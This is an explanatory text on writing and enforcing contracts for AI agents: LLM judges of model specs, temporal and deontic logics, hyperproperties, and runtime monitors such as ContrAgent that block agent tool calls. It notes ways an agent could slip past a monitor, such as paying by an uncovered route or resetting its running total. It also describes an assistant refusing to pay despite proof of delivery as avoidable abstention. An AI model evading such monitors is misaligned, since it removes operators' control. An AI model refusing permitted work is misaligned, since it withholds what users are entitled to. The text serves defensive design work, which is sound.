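He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models. Five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B) each judged whether the responses in 1,000 real conversations per rule complied with that rule. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about recognising a right to equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than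 85 per cent of conversations.

These rates make disagreement look more common than it would be between the two parties to a contract, because one dissenter among five breaks a consensus. If each of five models independently has a 90 per cent chance of finding a response compliant, any two of them agree 82 per cent of the time, but all five agree only 59 per cent of the time.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) report the agreement between pairs of judges in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They gave three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the whole of OpenAI's model spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. Each judge decided whether responses from five OpenAI models were compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The main samples held 1,000 scenarios each, and every scenario forces a choice between two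 values. In one, a user has to present to the board in half an hour and wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

Any two of the three judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, and Fleiss' kappa corrects for it. If P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

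which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42. Together with P = 0.70, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 48 per cent of the time. The judges differed largely because they interpreted the document's principles and wording differently.

People disagree too, though perhaps less. Dantas and colleagues had three researchers apply the written inclusion criteria of their review to 37 papers. They were unanimous on 32, with a kappa of 0.81. The comparison isn't fair, since Zhang and colleagues built their scenarios to be hard and the three researchers were co-authors from the same field. Although all three used the same criteria, in three of the five disagreements the lead reviewer kept a paper that both colleagues excluded, which Dantas and colleagues attribute to a policy of keeping papers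 when in doubt.

A contract can specify how to resolve doubt. He et al. tried this by giving models one of twelve instructions adapted from legal interpretation, such as to read a rule narrowly or to read it broadly in light of its purpose. They tested the five rules that had caused the most disagreement on 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no such instruction. But different instructions helped with different rules, so the parties would have to test an instruction on clause 4 before relying on it.

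Rewording the rules had a larger effect. Here He and colleagues used a single judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, and ran it under each of the twelve instructions to imitate twelve readers. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced the disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the readers finds a response compliant, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

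which is 0 when all agree and 1 when they split evenly. A split of eleven to one gives 0.41. The table shows the average over 5,000 conversations for the five rules they reworded.

| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | respect | not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
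| Freedom of thought and religion | respect | not contain content that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | minimise | prioritise actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | minimise | prioritise actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but the first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something. A reply with a pancake recipe plainly doesn't promote torture, but it is debatable whether it discourages torture. Some of the gain in agreement probably comes from the rule demanding less. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments need not match what the author of a rule intended. The same could happen if clause 4 were changed from "the goods are of reasonable quality" to "The seller must not ship goods that are unfit for use".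 The new wording would cause fewer disputes, but it would allow the seller to ship the chipped plate.

Disagreement between models can also help the parties find bad clauses before they sign. Zhang and colleagues had twelve models respond to more than 300,000 scenarios and found substantial divergence in over 70,000. All five OpenAI models failed to comply with their own spec in 1.1 per cent of a random sample of scenarios, compared with 5.1 per cent of scenarios where those five had responded very differently from one another. A closer look at such cases turned up principles that contradict each other or allow several readings. The buyer and the seller could run several models on invented deliveries and rewrite clause 4 where the verdicts differ.

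### A judge appointed by the contract

The parties can agree that only one reading of clause 4 counts, instead of making all models read it alike. They name a model, a prompt and the part of the record the model will be given, and accept its answer as the verdict. A related idea in law is generative interpretation, the use of a language model to interpret contracts and other legal texts. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman introduced the term in their 2024 article *Generative Interpretation*. According to *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), legal scholarship had included forms of computer-assisted interpretation for over a decade, but the launch of ChatGPT and its rivals led some to argue that its time had come.

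A court that uses a model in this way is still trying to determine what the contract means. An appointed judge has a simpler task, because the parties have agreed in advance to accept its answer. That agreement doesn't make the verdict correct, since a coin toss on a public ledger would also give every party the same verdict. The judge is better than a coin toss only if it tends to accept the deliveries that the parties would accept and reject the others, and the parties can test this only on cases where they already agree.

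Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can return different verdicts on the same photograph, and its provider may later change or withdraw it. The parties could keep their own copy of an open model, or agree that the first signed verdict is final. A final verdict ends the dispute, but the seller couldn't rely on an answer obtained before shipping, because the verdict in the dispute might differ.

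A judge may be more consistent if it is asked a more structured question. Zhang and colleagues observe that models often give unreliable and inconsistent results when asked directly for a numerical score. They therefore had Claude 4 Opus first describe a range of possible answers to each question, from strongly favouring a value to strongly opposing it, and then match each response to one of the descriptions. For clause 4, the parties could describe a clearly acceptable plate, a borderline one and an unacceptable one, and ask the judge which one the delivered plate most resembles. Human judgments also change over time. In the screening test that Dantas and colleagues ran, the lead reviewer excluded three papers that the same reviewer had earlier included in the review.

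A repeatable judge can still be biased. All five models that He and colleagues tested tended to read rules broadly, but to different degrees. Zhang and colleagues found that the values models favour when the spec is unclear differ between companies. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok put efficiency first. Choosing a judge therefore partly sets the terms of the contract. If both sides know that a judge is strict about chips, the seller can charge a little more. If only the buyer knows, because its assistant runs on the same model as the judge, the buyer has an advantage that isn't written in the contract.

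The parties will also try to win the judge over, for instance by seeking sympathy. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the sympathetic portrayal did not. A seller who pleads hardship might therefore fail to sway such a judge.

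A seller might do better by citing invented earlier verdicts. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, courts already receive more and more filings with legal citations made up by AI. The contract can reduce this risk by limiting the judge to photographs, measurements and a verified list of past verdicts, with no text from either side. However, this also excludes facts that nobody thought to provide for, such as a smell of solvent, and being able to respond to such facts was one reason for having a standard.

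A panel of judges is harder to win over than a single judge, and can be more accurate if the judges' errors are largely independent. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are fully independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is no better than one judge. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) likewise say that safeguards combined in a market of agents should fail in largely uncorrelated ways. Three copies of one model would therefore be little better than one, and models from different companies may still share errors because their training data is similar.

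The contract also has to specify how the panel decides. Zhang and colleagues looked at the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most. By majority vote of the three judges, all five models failed in 9.7 per cent of these scenarios. With the same judgments, the share was 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

Whether a model is a good judge depends on what people want from a judge. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran's view that human judges are better because they can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. Posner and Saran also conclude that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided nearly as law students do. That conclusion assumes that professionals judge better than students, and the experiment concerned an appeal with legal precedents, not the condition of a plate. For clause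 4, a judge that sticks to its earlier verdicts on chips has an advantage, since the seller can plan around them. It would be weaker on a defect that no earlier verdict covers.

Speakers at a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* agreed that language models should not be the final arbiter in a legal dispute, though several found them useful in legal work. The buyer and the seller can follow this advice and still use a model for most disputes by letting either side appeal to a human expert for a fee. Appeals bring back some of the cost b in Kaplow's comparison, but only when one side expects the expert to disagree with the model and thinks the difference is worth the fee.

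## Expressiveness: what a contract language can say

A judge can settle what clause 4 means, but the parties still need a language in which to write all five clauses. Languages differ in the permitted sets they can describe. Let P(L) be the family of permitted sets that language L can describe. Language L₂ is more expressive than L₁ if it can describe every permitted set that L₁ can, and at least one more:

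P(L₁) ⊊ P(L₂).

Two languages are incomparable if each can describe a set that the other can't. The definition of expressiveness ignores ease of use. Regular expressions, which build patterns from choice, sequence and repetition, are more expressive than the temporal logic introduced below. Yet *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) calls them too low-level for requirements over time, because they have no direct way to write "not" or "and".

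### Lists of allowed actions

The simplest contract is a list of allowed actions. The buyer could let the assistant order, pay and complain, and forbid everything else. The list could also limit single actions, for example by capping each payment at 500 euros. The permitted set then contains every trace made of allowed actions, in any order and repeated any number of times. A list that permits "order, delivery, payment" therefore also permits "order, payment, delivery", so it can't express clause 2.

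Xiao and colleagues constructed four traces in which every call is legitimate on its own but the full sequence breaks a rule. An agent issues a refund before the policy check, changes a file after a money-laundering check has frozen it, makes more than two transfers, or sends something without renewed confirmation after reading untrusted content. Their monitor caught all four, while a guard that checks one call at a time caught none. They designed the traces to have this result, so it shows what such a guard can't do but doesn't measure how often the problem arises.

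### Order in time

Linear temporal logic adds order. Its version for finite traces, LTLf, has four main operators. Here φ and ψ stand for statements that are true or false at each position of the trace:

- X φ (next): there is a next position, and φ holds there.
- F φ (eventually): φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ (always): φ holds now and at every later position.
- φ U ψ (until): ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position before that.

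A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first position. The trace "order, delivery, payment" satisfies X deliver, F pay and ¬pay U deliver, but not G ¬pay.

Clause 2 becomes

(¬pay U deliver) ∨ G ¬pay,

which is the earlier formula ¬pay W deliver written out. Clause 3 becomes

G(complain → F answer).

*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) reports that the logic is strictly less expressive when "eventually" (F) is its only temporal operator. Clause 2, for example, can't be written with F alone.

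Full LTLf has limits too. Suppose every depot scans a parcel once on arrival and once on departure, and the log doesn't distinguish the two. A parcel that has left all its depots must then have an even number of scans. LTLf can't express that the number is even, but regular expressions can, and so can LDLf, a logic that combines LTLf with regular expressions.

### Safety and liveness

Clause 2 is a safety property, which means that any breach is certain after finitely many steps. If the assistant pays before delivery, nothing that happens later can undo the breach. Clause 3 is a liveness property, which means that any unfinished run could still fulfil it.

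In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) trace the ideas of safety and liveness to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport and cite a theorem that every set of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the formula ¬pay U deliver combines the safety property "no payment before delivery" with the liveness property "a delivery eventually happens".

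A deadline turns clause 3 into a safety property. If the seller must answer within the next two actions, the formula is

G(complain → (X answer ∨ X X answer)),

and the breach is certain once two other actions have followed the complaint. This matters for enforcement, because a monitor can block a premature payment but can't block a silence that might still end. A deadline is also a stricter clause, since it forbids late answers that the original wording permits.

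### Rules that only look back

Some rule languages in use have no temporal operators. One is Datalog, a language from database research, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Whenever an agent proposes an action, their program FORGE collects facts about the action and about earlier events, and derives everything that follows from those facts and the rules. It blocks the action if the results include "deny", allows it if they include "allow" but not "deny", and applies a default if they include neither.

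Clause 2 fits this scheme well:

Deny(a) if Payment(a) and not Delivered.

Palumbo and colleagues give a rule of the same form that denies a protected call made without an approval. Clause 3 can't be written this way because, as Xiao and colleagues point out, such a policy can require that something happened earlier, but not that something happens later. FORGE evaluates its rules only when an agent proposes an action, so ignoring a complaint doesn't trigger them. The parties could block the seller's next sale until it answers, but a seller with no more sales to make could ignore the complaint indefinitely.

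Datalog can, however, express some rules that LTLf can't. Suppose the assistant is about to pay into an account whose number came from an unverified email and passed through a summary, a note and a message from another agent. Two Datalog rules cover chains of any length: an event is tainted if it is untrusted input, and it is tainted if it depends on a tainted event. LTLf has no operator for following such a chain. Xiao and colleagues' test for untrusted data compares values, so it loses track of information that a model has rewritten.

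Palumbo and colleagues also treat events as only partly ordered. In their model, one event precedes another only if the same party produced them in that order, or if a chain of messages or tool results connects them. Suppose the carrier scans the parcel at 10:00 and the assistant pays at 10:05, before it learns of the scan. By the clock, the assistant has kept clause 2, but only by luck. In FORGE's model, the delivery doesn't precede the payment. Parties who use LTLf can draw the same distinction by writing the clause to refer to the receipt of news of the scan instead of the scan itself.

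### Counters and data

Clause 1 limits a running total. If "paid" is the sum of all payments so far, before refunds, the clause is

G(paid ≤ 500).

Xiao and colleagues' monitor updates such counters with every action and passes only the result of the comparison, true or false, to the temporal formula.

Clause 1 doesn't strictly need a counter. Payments come in whole cents, so there are 50,001 possible totals from 0 to 500 euros. A machine with one state for each total and one for a breach could check the clause. An equivalent LTLf formula exists, but it would be impractical to read.

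Counters add expressiveness when a clause compares two quantities that have no fixed limit. In a long series of sales, for example, the parties might require that there are never more payments than deliveries. LTLf can't express this, because every LTLf formula translates into a machine with finitely many states. If the machine has n states, then two of the n + 1 runs that start with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n deliveries must leave it in the same state. Call their numbers of deliveries i and j, with i < j. If j payments follow in each run, the run with j deliveries satisfies the clause and the run with i deliveries breaks it, but the machine must accept both or reject both.

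Data lets a contract connect one event to another, as in "refunds go to the account that paid". Clause 3 turns out to need this as well. The trace "complaint, complaint, answer" satisfies G(complain → F answer), because one answer is later than both complaints. If every complaint is to have its own answer, the complaints need numbers, and the formula becomes

for every number x: G(complain(x) → F answer(x)).

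Clarkson and Schneider include the same link in their definition of guaranteed service, which uses a test of whether a response belongs to a given request.

### Probabilities and degrees

A contract may tolerate some failures. If it says "The seller answers at least 95 per cent of complaints" and this applies within one run, a checker needs only two counters. If it says "Every complaint has at least a 95 per cent chance of an answer", one unanswered complaint doesn't show whether the seller complies.

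Clarkson and Schneider make a similar distinction for average response times. Suppose a seller has 100 runs with one complaint each, and answers 99 of them after half an hour and one after 20 hours. The average over all runs is (99 × 0.5 + 20) / 100, or about 0.7 hours. The seller meets a one-hour limit on that average, but would miss the limit if it applied to the average within each run, because one run averages 20 hours. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* writes such targets into the contract. A contract might require, for instance, that 95 per cent of test cases succeed in every one of several repeated trials, and it tolerates no failures of safety rules.

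### Duties that follow a breach

Deontic logic is the logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The version by Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, has an operator for repairs. C ▶ C′ means that C′ applies if someone breaks C. In their example, two robots have to lift a package together, and a robot that fails to help gets a second chance. The seller's duties could be

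O(answer) ▶ O(refund),

where O stands for an obligation and the refund is 20 euros.

Under the repair operator, a seller that ignores a complaint and then refunds has broken one obligation and made up for it, whereas under an "or" in temporal logic it has kept the contract, and paying 20 euros to ignore a complaint is a legitimate choice. In this contract, both permit the same runs: those in which the seller answers, and those in which it fails to answer and then refunds. To record the difference, a verdict has to show more than whether a run is permitted. Azzopardi, Pace and colleagues (2016), in *Contract Automata*, therefore mark each step, for each party, as compliant, as a breach with a repair still open, or as a breach without one. Kharraz and colleagues also count each party's violations, so that two runs with violations can be compared.

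A contract with several parties also needs rules for blame. The logic of Kharraz and colleagues uses a separate trace of each party's attempts, and a joint action succeeds only if both parties attempt it. Suppose the carrier has a duty to hand over the parcel. The carrier is to blame if it doesn't try, whether or not the assistant was ready, and the assistant is to blame if the carrier tries but the assistant refuses to sign. A log of completed handovers would be empty in both cases, so the language has to refer to attempts. This would deal with an assistant that delays payment by refusing to sign, but the logic covers only two parties that act synchronously, and the sale has three.

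Permissions are harder to check. In an ordinary permitted set, a permission is the absence of a prohibition, but Azzopardi and colleagues treat it as a claim on the other party. If a passenger may board with one piece of hand luggage, the airline is in breach as soon as its system offers no way to do so, even if the passenger brings none. Checking this requires information about what the airline's system could have done, and a trace contains only what it did. Under Kharraz and colleagues' definition, the airline is in breach only if a passenger tries to board with luggage and the airline doesn't cooperate, so a record of attempts is enough to detect a breach.

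### Relations between several runs

Clause 5 requires the same price for two buyers who differ only in where they live. No permitted set can express this:

1. A seller that charges everyone 480 euros complies, so the set must contain the trace in which a buyer in Lyon pays 480.
2. A seller that charges everyone 520 euros complies too, so the set must contain the trace in which a buyer in Nice pays 520 for the same order.
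3. A seller that charges 480 in Lyon and 520 in Nice then produces only traces in the set, so it would count as compliant, although it breaks clause 5.

Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. A trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. If T is the set of all traces a seller can produce, the seller satisfies a trace property P when T ⊆ P and a hyperproperty H when T ∈ H. Each set in H is the complete behaviour of an acceptable seller.

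LTLf formulas refer to one trace at a time. HyperLTL, a logic from *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), can refer to several at once. In simplified form, clause 5 is

∀π ∀π′: same order apart from the address → same price,

where π and π′ range over the seller's traces. This follows a pattern in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020): for every pair of traces, the outputs must not differ as long as the observed inputs don't. Security researchers use the same pattern for secrecy, with a secret in place of the address. One pair of traces can prove a breach, but matching pairs don't prove compliance, because the next pair may differ.

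Similar problems arise whenever a clause compares what happened with what could have happened. The buyer can see from one run that the parcel arrived, but not whether the carrier took the shortest route. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) uses a similar example to explain why some requirements need more than one trace to check.

The exact wording matters more for hyperproperties than for ordinary clauses. A seller that satisfies a trace property still satisfies it after dropping some of its behaviours, but Clarkson and Schneider show that this can fail for hyperproperties. If the seller gives random discounts, it breaks clause 5 as written, so the parties might require only that the same prices be possible at every address. A seller that charges 480 or 520 euros at random everywhere then complies. If it drops some behaviours, so that Lyon always pays 480 and Nice always pays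 520, it no longer complies. The original clause 5 avoids this problem because removing behaviours can't create a new pair with different prices.

The parties can also avoid hyperproperties by treating the seller's whole sales log as a single trace. Clause 5 then compares two entries in one record, which needs data but no quantifiers over runs. But the log contains only actual orders, so if nobody in Nice ordered, the parties can't tell from it what a buyer there would have paid.

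### Clause 4 and undefined words

Clause 4 is easy to write in LTLf as G(deliver → reasonable). The formula is useless only because nobody has defined "reasonable". None of the additions described so far would help, since each connects statements that a program can already evaluate.

Xiao and colleagues encountered this limit when they tested their contracts on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records, 301 of them unsafe. The contracts caught 87 per cent of the unsafe records. They described the misses as "semantic rather than procedural", and no fixed check on tool calls could have decided those cases.

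Once the parties define "reasonable" or appoint a judge, clause 4 becomes one of the simplest in the contract. They can replace the word with "the judge has accepted the photograph", and LTLf is then more than expressive enough. FORGE similarly lets a policy rule call an outside classifier.

### Enough expressiveness for different agents

One way to control an agent is to prescribe its steps. Suppose the assistant must compare prices, confirm the address and read the reviews before it orders. These three checks can come in six orders, and a contract that prescribes one of them rejects the other five for no good reason. The parties can require the checks without fixing their order:

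(¬order W compare) ∧ (¬order W address) ∧ (¬order W reviews).

This matters more when the agents differ. A prescribed step such as "ask the user to confirm in the chat" works for the assistant but not for the carrier's planner, which doesn't use language. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore judges whether an agent gathered the required evidence, stayed within its limits and reached an acceptable outcome. Calling tools in a different order counts as a failure only if the contract requires a strict order, such as an identity check before access to a record.

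Some acceptable outcomes leave the agent's task unfinished. The agent abstains when it withholds an action or conclusion because the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. It escalates when it passes the decision to a responsible human, and clarifies when it asks the user what an ambiguous request means. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* distinguishes these outcomes because they indicate different causes: a gap in the evidence, a risk, or an unclear request.

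It then assigns every run to one of five classes. The table lists them from worst to best, with examples for the moment the seller asks for payment.

| Class | Example from the sale |
|---|---|
| Prohibited action | The assistant pays although the parcel is still in the depot. |
| Incorrect conclusion | The carrier's system is down, and the assistant reports that the parcel never arrived. |
| Avoidable abstention | The delivery scan is available, but the assistant refuses to pay. |
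| Appropriate abstention | The carrier's system is down, and the assistant withholds payment and says which record is missing. |
| Correct resolution | The assistant finds the scan and pays. |

An assistant that never does anything breaks none of the sale's five clauses, but here its refusals count against it. The distinction between the two kinds of abstention doesn't need an especially expressive language. Let "proof" mean that the assistant has a current delivery scan. The formula

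G(request → F(pay ∨ abstain ∨ escalate)) ∧ G((abstain ∨ escalate) → ¬proof)

requires a response to every payment request and forbids the assistant to avoid payment when it has proof. Clause 2 still applies, so it can't pay too early either. The parties could add other grounds for escalation, such as a suspicious account number.

The formula needs a record detailed enough to log "the carrier has no scan" and "the carrier's system did not reply" as different events. Otherwise, a checker can't identify the incorrect conclusion in the table. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* illustrates this with a program that has to allocate 600 kilowatts across two data centres. One has 400 kilowatts available, and the record for the other is missing. A common coding shortcut treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts, while the version written to the contract reports insufficient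 evidence. The test is small and doesn't involve a language model, and the paper's other case study uses invented numbers. The classes are a plausible scheme for writing contracts, but there is little evidence so far of how well they work for agents in use.

### The price of richer languages

Checking one finished trace usually still takes little computation. Datalog rules of the kind FORGE uses always produce an answer, in time that grows polynomially with the number of facts. It is harder to check whether a contract is consistent, that is, whether anything can satisfy it.

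A list of allowed actions can always be satisfied, because the empty trace satisfies it. For an LTLf formula, checking whether any trace satisfies it takes memory that grows at most polynomially with the formula's length, but the known methods can take exponential time. A more expressive logic doesn't always raise this memory bound. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2021) proves the same bound for a logic as expressive as LDLf. Kharraz and colleagues translate their deontic contracts into automata whose size can grow exponentially with the contract, and checking an agent against a contract is subject to the same growth.

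With unrestricted counters, checking whether a contract is consistent can become undecidable, so no program can answer correctly for every contract. Two counters that can rise and fall without limit and be tested for zero are enough to describe the run of any computer program. A general consistency check would then have to determine whether an arbitrary program halts, which is impossible.

Xiao and colleagues avoid this by treating comparisons as plain statements and adding obvious arithmetic facts, such as that a count of at most five can't be above seven. This keeps the check manageable, but it could miss the conflict between "the transfer count never exceeds one" and "two transfers must happen" unless it also includes the fact that each transfer raises the count.

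Whether a program can decide the consistency of hyperproperties depends on their quantifiers. Clause 5 concerns every pair of runs, so it needs only "for every", and consistency is decidable for HyperLTL formulas that use no other quantifier. The weaker clause about random discounts requires that for every run in Lyon there is a run in Nice with the same price. No program can decide consistency for all formulas that combine "for every" and "there is" in this way.

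## Enforceability: preventing, detecting and answering a breach

A clause that a program can check in under a millisecond may still not protect anyone. If the seller ignores a complaint, every checker can report that the seller broke clause 3, but the buyer still has no answer.

A contract can be enforceable in three senses. Prevention stops a breach before it takes effect, as when a payment service rejects a transfer that would breach the contract by bringing the total to 550 euros. Detection establishes afterwards that a breach took place and who committed it. A consequence, such as a lost deposit, leaves the party that committed the breach worse off than if it had complied. Consequences depend on detection, because nobody can penalize a party for a breach that went unnoticed. Prevention requires neither, but someone must control the action when it happens.

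*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the safeguards around an agent in a similar way. Preventive safeguards, such as permission gates, act before the agent does. Detective safeguards, such as execution logs, work during or after the action. Corrective safeguards, such as undoing a change or calling in a human, follow detection. They limit the damage but don't necessarily penalize the responsible party. For example, a seller that has to send a missing answer a week late has lost nothing by waiting.

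### What a halting monitor can prevent

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which requirements a monitor can enforce if it runs alongside a program and stops it just before a forbidden step. His argument rests on three premises:

1. The monitor has only the steps of the current run so far. It knows neither the later steps nor the other runs that the program could have produced.
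2. It can intervene only by halting the program.
3. It must not halt a run that complies.

It follows that the monitor can enforce only safety properties. If a requirement is not a safety property, it forbids some run that could, at every step, still become a permitted one. If the monitor halts that run at some step, it must also halt a permitted run that is identical up to that step. If the monitor never halts it, the forbidden run goes ahead.

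Clause 3 has this problem, because the seller may still answer an open complaint. Halting the seller would also guarantee that the complaint is never answered.

Schneider leaves the third premise implicit, but the argument depends on it. Without it, a monitor could prevent all premature payments by halting every sale at the first step. Any requirement stricter than clause 2 also guarantees clause 2, but forbids harmless runs.

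Clause 5, on equal prices, compares several runs, so it fails because of the first premise. Schneider makes the same point about information flow, which concerns what an observer can infer about a secret from a program's behaviour. Monitors for information flow therefore enforce a stricter requirement that can be checked on one run. For clause 5, the stricter requirement could be that the seller charges only prices from a published list that doesn't mention addresses.

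### Monitors that edit the run

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) relaxes the second premise by studying monitors that can also suppress an action or insert one of their own. Suppose the assistant tries to pay on Tuesday and the parcel arrives on Wednesday. A halting monitor ends the run on Tuesday, while an editing monitor holds the payment until after the delivery scan, so the trace is "order, delivery, payment" and the sale goes through.

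Ligatti and colleagues require an editing monitor to be sound, so that the resulting run always satisfies the requirement, and transparent, so that a run that already complied keeps its meaning. They prove that such monitors can enforce safety properties, and also some liveness properties and some requirements that are neither. Roughly, the enforceable requirements are those under which an endless run is acceptable if and only if the run so far complies infinitely often. The monitor withholds actions while the run so far does not comply and releases them together once it does.

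The simple form of clause 3 belongs to this class, since the run is in order whenever no complaint is outstanding. The monitor would withhold the complaint until the answer came and then release both, but a seller can't answer a complaint it hasn't received. The proof treats the run as the output of one program, whereas in the sale the complaint and the answer come from different companies.

Inserting an action has limits too. If the monitor itself replied "We have received your complaint", it would satisfy clause 3 as written but would not help the person who complained. Insertion is useful when the monitor can do what that person needs, such as paying a refund from money it holds. Delay also suits some actions better than others. A bank transfer can wait a day, but a language-model agent that has looked up a price usually needs the result before it can choose its next step.

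No monitor can enforce a requirement that even the empty run breaks. Ligatti and colleagues show that, among the safety properties a program can decide, this is the only one that is unenforceable in principle, though more are unenforceable in practice.

### Events that a monitor can't block

A monitor can record that time has passed but can't prevent it from passing. Schneider noticed that this makes some safety properties unenforceable. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this by dividing actions into those a monitor can block and those it can only observe.

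They compare two rules. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can block logins during that period, so the rule is enforceable. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request, provided the system doesn't stop in the meantime. If three units pass without a delivery, the run still complies and the monitor must let it continue. The next tick of the clock then breaks the rule, and the monitor can't block a tick, so this rule is not enforceable.

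Basin and colleagues conclude that a requirement is enforceable only if every breach becomes certain at a step that the monitor can block. A program with a list of the blockable actions can decide whether a requirement meets this condition, provided a finite automaton can express the requirement, as it can for every LTLf clause.

"The seller answers within two days" is therefore a safety property that no monitor can enforce. A deadline counted in actions works better, because the monitor can block the seller's other business until the seller answers. A seller with no more business to do can still stay silent, so the clause has to allow silence in that case.

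Clause 2 resembles the login rule. The monitor only has to read the scan, and it can block the payment. The table sorts all five clauses this way.

| Clause | What a monitor can prevent | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 500 euros | Any payment that exceeds the limit | Payments by a route it doesn't cover |
| 2. No payment before delivery | Any payment before the scan | A false scan |
| 3. Every complaint gets an answer | Other business by the seller while a complaint is open | Silence |
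| 4. Reasonable quality | Dispatch before the appointed judge accepts the goods | Damage on the way, or a wrong verdict |
| 5. Equal prices | Prices that aren't on a published list | Unequal prices as such, from one run |

Clauses 1 and 2 are the most enforceable, but only if every payment passes through the monitor. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if "send" covers every way of sending one, including those deep in the program. Similarly, the assistant might be able to pay by card, by bank transfer or by asking another agent to pay. The assistant must also be unable to alter the monitor's memory, because if it could reset the running total to zero, it could spend without limit.

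### ContrAgent: a contract as an automaton

ContrAgent, a monitor by Xiao and colleagues, sits between a language-model agent and its tools and checks each call before the tool runs. Its contracts are built on predicates, which are true-or-false tests that an ordinary program can run. Some test whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern or whether the caller has a permission. Others compare a count, an amount or a total with a bound.

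In one example, a contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to 42 dollars. The agent has approval but proposes a refund of 50 dollars. "The agent calls the refund tool" is true and "the amount is at most 42" is false, so the monitor rejects the call before any money moves.

Temporal operators connect the predicates into a formula, and the formula translates into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads the trace. The automaton for clause 2 has three:

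- **Waiting** is the starting state. An order or any other neutral action leaves the automaton there. A delivery moves it to Delivered, and a payment moves it to Broken.
- **Delivered** has no exit. Whatever happens next, the clause stays satisfied.
- **Broken** has no exit either. Nothing that happens next can repair the breach.

Suppose the assistant orders, tries to pay, looks up the parcel and tries to pay again. The order leaves the automaton in Waiting. The first payment would move it to Broken, so the monitor rejects the payment and removes it from the trace, leaving the automaton in Waiting. The lookup returns "delivered", which moves the automaton to Delivered, and the second payment goes through.

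The automaton for clause 3 has only two states, one with no complaint outstanding and one with an answer owed. A complaint moves it from the first to the second, and an answer moves it back. Neither state is a dead end, so the monitor never has to reject an action, as Schneider's result predicts.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

While a run is unfinished, a formula can be satisfied for good, violated for good, satisfied for now or violated for now. In the automaton for clause 2, the Waiting state means the clause is satisfied for now. An unanswered complaint leaves clause 3 violated for now.

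ContrAgent runs one automaton for the assumption and another for the guarantee, and combines the results into a verdict on the contract:

| Verdict | Unfinished run | Finished run |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption has failed for good | The trace breaks the assumption |
| FAIL | The guarantee has failed for good and the assumption hasn't | The trace meets the assumption but breaks the guarantee |
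| ACTIVE | Neither has happened | The trace meets both |

IDLE indicates a fault in the agent's surroundings, and FAIL indicates a fault in the agent. When several contracts apply at once, ContrAgent reports separately whether any assumption failed and whether the agent broke any guarantee, so the operator knows whether to check the carrier's scanner or the assistant.

A later event can change who is blamed. Suppose the assistant's contract assumes that the carrier never withdraws a scan. In a recorded run, the assistant pays before any scan, and the verdict is FAIL. The carrier then scans the parcel and withdraws the scan the next day. The assumption has permanently failed, so the definition changes the verdict from FAIL to IDLE, even though the withdrawn scan had nothing to do with the early payment. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the attribution stays provisional until the end of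 the run if an assumption concerns later events. The parties can avoid the problem by giving clause 2 no assumption about scans.

After rejecting a call, ContrAgent lets the agent continue and, by default, tells it which contract was involved and, if possible, what to do instead, such as checking the refund policy first. A contract can also redirect the call to a safe alternative or pass the decision to a human. If an answer is still outstanding at the end of the session, the monitor reminds the agent before the verdict becomes final. Schneider considered notifying a program instead of halting it and found that adding this option doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable requirements.

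### Four tests of ContrAgent

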